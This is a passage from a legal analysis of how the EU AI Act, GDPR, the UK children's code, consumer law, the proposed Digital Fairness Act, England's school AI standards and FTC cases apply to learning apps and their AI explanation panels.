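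Annex III lists the high-risk uses. In education, these are deciding who gets admitted, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Evaluating learning outcomes matters most for learning apps. According to the text reproduced in Media and Learning's *AI in Education* (2026), this category includes cases where the results "steer the learning process" in educational institutions.

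The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples of what is on the high-risk list. Software that grades tests counting towards a final mark is on it. The list doesn't cover a language app that students use by choice and that leads to no credential, or a pronunciation tool if only the learner uses its feedback.

These examples seem narrower than the law. Wiski estimated pupils' levels and used the estimates to choose exercises, which is steering in the ordinary sense. Yet the Commission leaves out a learning companion for neurodivergent students that creates personalised pathways and informs teaching, because schools would not use it to set grades or assess learning. A court might disagree, and the examples come from draft guidelines that were open for comment until 23 July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the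 Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidelines on classification.

Some systems on the list are exempt from high-risk status because they perform only a narrow task. One of the Commission's examples is a program that calculates a student's average mark. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating them from their data. A learner model does roughly that, so a company whose app uses one for grading probably could not claim the exemption.

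### From private practice to school grades

The hypothetical vocabulary app could move from one category to another without any change to its code. In this example, the app is assumed to count as AI and now produces a report at the end of each unit.

| Use of the app | Probable status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| A learner practises at home by choice | Not high-risk |
| A class uses it for practice, and the results do not affect grades | Probably not high-risk, but the law's wording leaves room for doubt |
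| A teacher uses the unit reports to help decide grades | High-risk |
| A college uses the ratings to place new students in beginner or advanced classes | High-risk |

The report does not have to determine the grade by itself. In the Commission's example, a learning assistant's reports on strengths and weaknesses only inform the teacher's decision at the end of the academic period.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by lawyers and promoted by Microsoft, advises looking for this purpose in a product's instructions, promotional materials and technical documents. If the company sells the unit reports as a grading aid, it is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the strictest duties.

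If a company intends an app only for practice but a school uses it for grading, the law may treat the school as the provider. The school would then have to document and test software whose code it has never seen. A school should therefore ask the company whether the app's reports are meant for grading before teachers use them for that.

### What high-risk status adds

Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to give instructions to deployers, the organisations that use the system. These must cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and how to interpret its output. For the vocabulary app, the instructions might warn teachers not to rely on a rating based on fewer than 50 answers. This would help teachers judge how far to trust a rating, but Article 13 does not require anyone to pass the warning on to pupils.

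Pupils are entitled to much less information. Under Article 26(11), a school that uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about people must tell those people that it is doing so. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, stress that this notice is connected to the right to an explanation in Article 86. Pupils who don't know that an AI contributed to their grade have no reason to ask for an explanation.

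The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the current wording of the right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It also requires that the person considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, which include the right to education. The deployer must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

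A final grade that keeps a pupil out of the next school year would probably be significant enough, while a mark on one vocabulary test would not. How far the decision must depend on the AI is less clear. An introductory passage in the Act refers to decisions based "mainly" on the AI's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner read the right more broadly, to cover any use that could substantially influence the result. If the app's report counts for 30% of a grade, the grade is not mainly based on the report, but that 30% could decide whether the pupil passes.

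They also argue that a deployer cannot avoid the duty to explain by claiming that it used a high-risk system only for a narrow task. Otherwise, schools could avoid the duty whenever they liked.

The explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, so "Our AI assessed your work" would not be enough. A school could instead write: "The app's report counted for 30% of your grade. It estimated that you knew 310 of the unit's 500 words, and this put you two points below the pass mark." A pupil could then dispute the estimate, the weight or the arithmetic.

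Article 86 does not clearly require the school to explain how the app estimated the 310 words. The school may not know, because its information comes from the company. Pupils also have to ask for an explanation, and they get it only after the decision. The right is therefore little help to someone deciding whether to believe a correction on the screen.

### Whether the postponement affects Article 86

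The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, amends the AI Act and postpones the duties for high-risk systems in education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delays three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules on classification, Article 13 and the duty to notify people. It does not delay Chapter IX, which contains the right to an explanation (Article 86). Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading pupils already have that right.

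This reading may be wrong because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk is among those postponed. One could reply that Annex III already lists the systems concerned.

The other argument, which is harder to answer, rests on the amended Article 111(2). If a high-risk system reached the market before the date when Chapter III starts to apply, the Act as a whole applies to its operators, including schools, only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Every system that schools use today reached the market before then. The Act's bans would still apply, but its rules for high-risk systems, including Article 86, would have no effect in schools before December 2027.

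This second reading seems stronger. CMS describes the exception for older systems as covering only the duties in Chapter III, which would allow Article 86 to apply now. But no court appears to have ruled on the question, so a pupil cannot yet count on the right.

The exception could also last well beyond December 2027. According to CMS, a company can keep selling a system that was on the market before the deadline, without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change. Learning apps change often, so many would lose this protection, but the Act does not specify how large a change must be to end it. Replacing a single rating with a neural network, as Duolingo did, would probably count. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they do not change.

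### Why an AI label does not explain the AI

Article 50 applies to many apps that are not high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that most of the article's duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

A chatbot tutor can meet this duty with the sentence "You are chatting with an AI." This usefully tells learners that no teacher is writing the replies. But like Khanmigo's general warnings, it does not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, and it does not explain how the tutor produces its replies.

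Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. According to CMS, the Commission's guidelines generally count translations as new content but not spelling and grammar corrections, so a language app may have to mark the translations it generates. Learners may never see the mark because it is meant for software. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

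An app without a chatbot or generated content, such as the vocabulary app, may have no duties under Article 50. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation and the proposed Digital Fairness Act concern deceptive design, and neither creates a general duty to explain how an app chooses exercises.

### Apps that claim to read moods

The AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. According to the European Commission, companies may not sell systems for this purpose either, except for medical and safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the postponement does not affect it.

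The Commission's guidelines on banned practices limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which come from a person's body or behaviour. The ban covers a system that infers frustration from a pupil's face, voice or way of typing, but not one that infers it from the content of a message, such as "I hate fractions". The guidelines also treat inferring students' interest and attention from biometric data as banned, so a company cannot avoid the ban by calling the feature "focus tracking".

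The guidelines use a language app that recognises emotions as an example of the ban's limits. Someone learning online outside an educational institution may use the app, but the ban applies if a school requires its students to use it, even for homework done at home.

An app that detects moods outside school is lawful under this rule but has other duties. Wendehorst and Dorffner include emotion recognition in their list of high-risk biometric uses. A language app that people use by choice would normally not be high-risk, but adding a camera feature that detects boredom could make it high-risk. It would then face strict duties from December 2027. Article 50 already requires whoever operates such a feature to tell people about it. The notice does not have to explain how the app infers boredom from a frown or how often it is wrong.

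If the app's "Adapting to your mood" message is only an animation, the app infers nothing and the ban does not apply, but the company is still misleading the school. A school can find out by asking which signal the app uses. It should refuse the feature if the app uses the camera. If the app uses no signal, the message is false.

### What data protection law adds

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, whether or not the system is high-risk. The right clearly covers decisions that a system makes without real human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. European data protection authorities give university admissions as an example. An app's choice of the next vocabulary exercise is unlikely to qualify.

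A company cannot always avoid the right to an explanation by leaving the final decision to someone else. Wendehorst and Dorffner describe a 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice on Schufa, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company's choice depends heavily on it. By the same logic, if a college relied heavily on a pronunciation app's score when admitting students, the company behind the app might have to explain the score.

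In February 2025 the court ruled on what such an explanation must contain. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

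Suppose a college automatically rejects applicants whose rating on the vocabulary app is below 1,300, and one applicant finishes a ten-question test at 1,240. The company could send the Elo formula, which most applicants could not use, or a log of all ten updates, which would bury the reason in detail. The ruling points to something more like this:

"You needed a rating of 1,300 and reached 1,240. Four more right answers would have been enough."

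The figure follows from the app's update step of 20. Answering a question right leaves the applicant's rating 20 points higher than answering it wrong would. By the end of the test the difference is slightly smaller, because the app then predicts a higher chance of right answers from the applicant. Three more right answers would have left the applicant just short. This explanation is faithful, and it changes with the applicant's answers. But it does not show whether people with ratings below 1,300 struggle on the course, so an applicant could understand the decision and still not know whether the test is any good.

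The court also ruled that a company cannot decide by itself to withhold an explanation on the grounds that it would reveal trade secrets. A company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 of the AI Act may have limited practical impact because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. The new right could matter more in schools, where teachers usually confirm grades. If they exercise real judgement, the decision is not fully automated, so the GDPR's rule does not clearly apply, but Article 86 can still cover it. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations and campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations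 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

A more modest right under the GDPR lets users of ordinary consumer apps obtain the personal data a company holds about them. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data, so a rating in a learner model very probably is too. A user of the vocabulary app could therefore ask for their rating even if the app never displays it.

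These rules may change. The EU is negotiating separate amendments to the GDPR, and usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that an agreement is expected in the first half of 2027.

### The UK children's code

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code (the children's code) applies to most commercial online services that under-18s are likely to use, including apps designed mainly for adults. The regulator and the courts must take the code into account when they apply data protection law, although it is not a statute. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties, it clearly covers apps that children choose to use at home.

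Under the code, companies should explain how they use children's data in prominent, plain language suited to the child's age. They should also give a short explanation when each use of the data begins. The vocabulary app could display "We use your answers to choose your next words" before the first exercise. This message is true and easy to understand, but it doesn't help a child judge whether the app has estimated their level correctly.

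A company should keep profiling off by default unless it has a compelling reason not to, taking account of the child's best interests. An app need not offer a switch for profiling that is essential to the service, such as adapting exercises in an adaptive course. Using the same learner model to target advertisements would be a different purpose, so the company could not justify it in the same way.

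When a school supplies the app, the code applies if the company helps decide how to use pupils' data, for instance if it uses their answers to develop new products. If the company only follows the school's instructions, the school is responsible for telling pupils what happens to their data.

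## Rules against explanations that mislead

Consumer law limits what a company can claim when it explains its AI, even if it had no duty to offer an explanation. These limits apply to most learning apps used at home, including many that have few duties under the AI Act. But lawmakers wrote the limits mainly to protect people's decisions about products, so a message that gets someone to subscribe is easier to challenge than one that gets them to believe a wrong correction.

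### The test in consumer law

The main EU law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which member states have put into their national laws. It covers what companies do before, during and after a sale. An explanation breaks the Directive's rule on misleading actions if it meets two conditions:

- It contains false information about the product, for instance about its main characteristics, or is likely to deceive the average consumer in some other way.
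- It is likely to cause that consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken.

The law treats the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. If a company aims an app at children, authorities consider what an average child would believe. Transactional decisions include more than purchases. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that entering a shop can be a transactional decision, so starting a free trial probably is too.

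Authorities can order a company to stop a misleading practice without proving that it meant to mislead anyone, so they do not have to decide whether a false explanation panel is a dark pattern or an honest mistake. They can also require evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the company provides none. This matters for explanations of AI because learners can seldom check them.

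The American test is similar. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, treats a claim or design as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably and to affect their decisions or conduct regarding the product. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them.

### How the vocabulary app's messages would fare

Applying this test to explanation panels is largely a matter of inference, because the best-known cases concern other kinds of claim.

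"Our neural network analysed your learning style" is the easiest message to challenge, because it is false. The company could argue, perhaps correctly, that nobody subscribes because of the words "neural network", since few learners care whether an app uses a network or a formula. But the company also promises a kind of personalisation that the app does not have, and people may well pay for that. The case would be stronger if the message appeared on the subscription page than only in a help menu.

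The company's own tests could supply the evidence. Suppose it showed 5,000 learners the false message and another 5,000 a true one, and 6% of the first group subscribed compared with 4% of the second. The gap would be more than four times its standard error, so the false message would almost certainly have changed some decisions.

**"Our AI picked this for you"** is much harder to challenge. It is true if the rating system counts as AI, because the learner's rating influences the choice. The Directive also bans misleading omissions, but only when the average consumer needs the missing information to make an informed decision. Few people would cancel a subscription because they learned that an app aims for a 70% success rate.

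An omission could matter more if the app secretly gave easier exercises to learners who seemed likely to cancel, because people would want to know that before paying for another year.

"Analysing your answers" is loosely true, but the Directive still covers it because factually correct information can be misleading if its overall presentation deceives people. An authority could argue that the three-second delay makes the presentation deceptive.

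It would also have to show a likely effect on their decisions. Buell and Norton's travel-site experiments would support this, since people were more willing to choose a slow site that displayed its work. The company could cite Tan and colleagues' chatbot experiment in response, in which delays made answers seem more thoughtful but had no significant effect on behaviour. Neither study involved a learning app, so evidence from the app itself would probably decide the case.

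If the animation had no effect on subscriptions but made learners accept more wrong corrections, the Directive would probably not apply, because accepting a correction is not a decision about the product. The American test might cover this case, since following an app's advice could count as conduct regarding the app, but this reading is untested.

The Directive also protects only consumers. A school that buys an app is not a consumer, so it cannot rely on the Directive when a supplier misleads it.

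### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the Directive. According to its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the regulation would keep the Directive's substance, including its rules on misleading actions and omissions. It would apply directly in every member state and add rules on digital design.

Article 10 matters most for explanation panels. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the article would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that fall under the Directive. Article 10 would cover every company with an online interface, including the maker of a small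 vocabulary app.

The wording doesn't make clear whether deceiving consumers is enough by itself. If it is, an authority could act against the "analysing" animation without showing that it affected subscriptions. But the word "otherwise" may mean that deception counts only as one way of distorting economic behaviour, in which case authorities would still need to show such an effect. Parliament and the member states could settle this by changing a few words.

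Even on the narrower reading, the proposal would make some cases easier. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal expressly treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. An authority could then challenge a false message that keeps people using a free app, even if they never pay.

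#### The list of banned designs

An annex would ban certain designs in all circumstances, so authorities would not have to prove their effect on consumers. The Next Web's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) cites a count of ten such designs, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) adds fake notifications, repeated attempts to get people to reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. None of these examples is an explanation of how an AI works.

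Some explanation features resemble practices that the Digital Fairness Act would target. A message such as "Our AI has noticed that you are struggling" might count as a fake notification if the app sends it to everyone on the third day. The law would also target fake countdowns, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* (2026). The "analysing" animation is similar because it too presents a scripted display as a real process. But a countdown hurries people into buying, while the animation makes them wait and may make the result more believable.

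The Commission could later add simulated analysis to the list without proposing a new law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this power is likely to raise a constitutional question, because only Parliament and the member states may decide the essential elements of EU legislation.

#### Early criticism

In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects that the proposal duplicates laws that authorities do not yet enforce consistently, and that several authorities would supervise the same practices. It also warns that the ban on repeated prompts could also prohibit useful reminders, such as those to check security warnings.

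CCIA also objects to the proposal's broader definition of vulnerable consumers, which would include people whose circumstances seriously impair their judgement. It fears that companies would have to monitor users to identify such people. This concern is weaker for learning apps, which already estimate what each user knows. But a beginner's ignorance of German grammar probably would not count as such a circumstance, even if it leaves them unable to judge a correction. Children would remain protected because of their age.

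Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks the proposal leaves too much to users. It would mostly require an off switch for addictive features such as streaks and endless scrolling. She welcomes the list of banned designs because existing law often prohibited these designs, but they spread while regulators had to argue each case. If the final list omits misleading explanations, authorities will still have to argue those cases one at a time.

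Sibony and colleagues want the Commission to be able to update the entire list of banned practices, not just its digital part. Consumer groups are more positive. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), issued the day before the proposal, supports clearer limits on manipulative design.

The Commission estimates that manipulative marketing costs EU consumers €10.3 billion a year. That figure does not show how much harm misleading explanations do, so it is a poor guide to how urgently authorities should act against them.

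In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. But Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force. Until then, learners in the EU must rely on the existing Directive.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has a high threshold, because all of the following must be true:

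- The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They cause someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The false message about learning styles would almost certainly not break the rule. It may lead someone to waste €80 on a subscription or practise inefficiently for a month, but neither is likely to count as significant harm. It is also unclear whether the AI system "uses" a deceptive technique when a designer wrote the message and the app only displays it.

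A chatbot tutor that makes false claims about itself would fit the wording better. For example, it might tell students that it has compared them with thousands of successful medical applicants and found them ready for the entrance exam, when it has no such data. A student who then stops revising and loses a university place could plausibly claim significant harm. An authority would still have to show that the deception was purposeful and not just a mistake by the language model.

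A related ban covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age. It may suit children's apps better because it does not require a deceptive technique, but it has the same threshold of significant harm. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the AI Act and several other EU digital laws as "narrow by design". Consumer law is more useful for ordinary explanation panels.

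### England's standards for AI in schools

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards, updated on 19 January 2026, address the wording of learning software much more directly. Four of their requirements are relevant to explanation panels.

Suppliers should not overstate what their tools can do, and should support any claims with "robust and transparent evidence". For example, a supplier that claims its chatbot tutor analyses learning styles would need evidence that it does.

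**Explanations should not express unjustified confidence.** A school could test for this by collecting 100 answers in which a tutor uses words such as "definitely" or "obviously". If 20 of them are wrong, the tutor's confidence is unjustified. The rule has some experimental support, since participants in a study by Park and colleagues reported fewer errors when the AI sounded confident.

Examples in the department's standard against manipulative or persuasive strategies include flattery, misleading the user and pressure to conform ("Your peers have already completed this task"). The message "Learners like you love this exercise!" might break this standard even if it is true. An accurate warning that an exercise is hard should be acceptable, because it helps learners interpret a mistake.

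Products should avoid wording that implies a person is behind the screen, except in limited role-play, such as practising a conversation in a foreign language. Instead of "I think", the department suggests "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". Users may prefer the first person, though. When Zhang and colleagues asked students to rank waiting messages, a detailed first-person style ranked highest.

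The suggested sentence names a source of data, but it would be the same for every suggestion and would not help a pupil spot a bad one. Removing "I think" makes a chatbot sound less human but does not make its explanations faithful. For example, "This system has analysed your learning style" would follow the advice on wording and still be false.

The rule also creates a problem for displayed reasoning, which language models often write in the first person. Another obstacle is that the standards expect products not to show full solutions by default. A school's chatbot tutor would therefore have to rewrite or hide much of its reasoning, at least until the pupil had made a genuine attempt.

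Besides avoiding misleading claims, suppliers should demonstrate that a product's decision-making processes are "understandable and accessible" to users and government agencies. A school could reasonably cite this requirement to object to "Our AI picked this for you", although the department does not specify how much a supplier must explain.

#### Legal force and reach

The Department for Education publishes the standards as guidance for suppliers to schools and colleges in England. They are not law and list no penalties, though some repeat duties that companies already have under data protection or equality law. Suppliers can assess themselves, as Teachmate did. A school can give the standards more force by writing them into its contract, so that a false claim about the AI becomes a breach.

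They cover only generative AI for educational settings. They would not cover the vocabulary app even in a classroom, because it calculates ratings and does not use generative AI. An adult who uses a chatbot tutor at home cannot rely on them either.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 covers home users throughout the UK. Its ban on misleading practices is much like the EU Directive's, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. However, the Act does not mention explanations of AI. The advice for schools is detailed but has little force.

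### American cases on AI claims

The FTC has applied its general rules on deception to several companies that made claims about AI. The lawyer Laura Kim quotes its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as wanting to enforce existing laws when conduct involves AI "no differently than when it does not". The law firm DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) counts three such cases brought between April 2025 and early February 2026.

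| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was "98 percent accurate" | Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text | A settlement that requires reliable evidence for claims about effectiveness |
| Growth Cave | Its "AI software" would automate nearly all the work of setting up and running an online course | Users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages by hand | Proposed orders against false claims that AI will make a product more profitable, effective or efficient |
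| Air AI | Its "conversational AI" could replace customer service staff and help buyers earn large sums | Many buyers did not earn the promised profits, and some lost as much as $250,000 | Still pending in February 2026 |

Workado and Growth Cave settled, so no court decided whether the allegations against them were true. The FTC asked a federal court to stop Air AI's claims. The FTC also alleged that the company rarely honoured its refund guarantees, so the case is only partly about AI.

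The Workado settlement shows how the FTC might treat a learning app that advertised 98% accuracy in marking essays. The app's maker would need evidence from the kind of essays its customers write. Part of Workado's problem was that it had developed its detector on academic writing but advertised it as accurate on much else.

The Growth Cave case is closer to that of an explanation panel, because the claim covered both what the software did and what customers would gain. DLA Piper reads the proposed orders as covering both false claims that a product uses AI and misleading claims that AI improves it. The vocabulary app's message about a neural network would clearly violate that standard if the company used it to suggest better results. But the orders bind only the defendants, so the FTC would need to bring a new case against the app's company.

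In another settlement Kim describes, Cleo AI agreed to pay $17 million over allegations that it had misled people about how much money they could get and when. The company used an AI risk classifier to decide how much cash to advance to each customer, but the dispute was not about the reasons for the classifier's decisions.

None of these cases concerned a feature that explained an AI's individual results. The closest parallel to an "analysing" message is an older case that didn't involve AI. In 2019 the retailer Office Depot and its supplier Support.com agreed to pay $35 million in total to settle FTC allegations about free computer checks. The software appeared to scan customers' computers for signs of malware. According to the FTC, it reported finding them whenever a customer answered yes to any of four opening questions, such as whether the computer was slow. Shop staff then used the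 results to sell repairs.

A learning app that displayed "Analysing your level" and then recommended its premium course to everyone would come close to this. The vocabulary app's animation is less serious, because the app does use the learner's answers and doesn't use the delay to sell anything. The computer checks also ended in a false diagnosis, so the case does not establish that a misleading delay before a genuine result is unlawful.

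### What each set of rules can catch

The table summarises how the rules would probably apply to explanation panels. "Material" means likely to affect the user's decisions about the product.

| Rules | False statement | True but empty statement | Misleading design without a false word |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive | Yes, if material | Only if it hides material information | Yes, if material |
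| Proposed Article 10 | Yes | Probably not | Yes, perhaps without proof of an economic effect |
| AI Act's manipulation ban | Only with significant harm and purposeful deception | Almost never | Only with significant harm and purposeful manipulation |
| English standards | Yes, but only as guidance | Possibly, because users should be able to understand decisions | Yes, but only as guidance |
| FTC rules | Yes, if material | Only if the omission misleads | Yes, if material |

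The laws cover statements that create false beliefs, so they mostly do not apply to empty statements like "Our AI picked this for you", which do not necessarily create one. Banning empty statements would be difficult, since much ordinary advertising is just as empty. A company could also comply with a ban by deleting the panel, which would leave learners no better informed.

Rules against misleading explanations give companies a reason to be vague. If an app displays "We estimate a 43% chance that you will answer correctly", learners and regulators can test that figure, and the company may have to defend it. A company that replaces a false message about learning styles with an empty one removes most of its legal risk. It may also keep much of the trust the false message earned, since empty explanations raised trust in Eiband and colleagues' nutrition app almost as much as detailed ones did.
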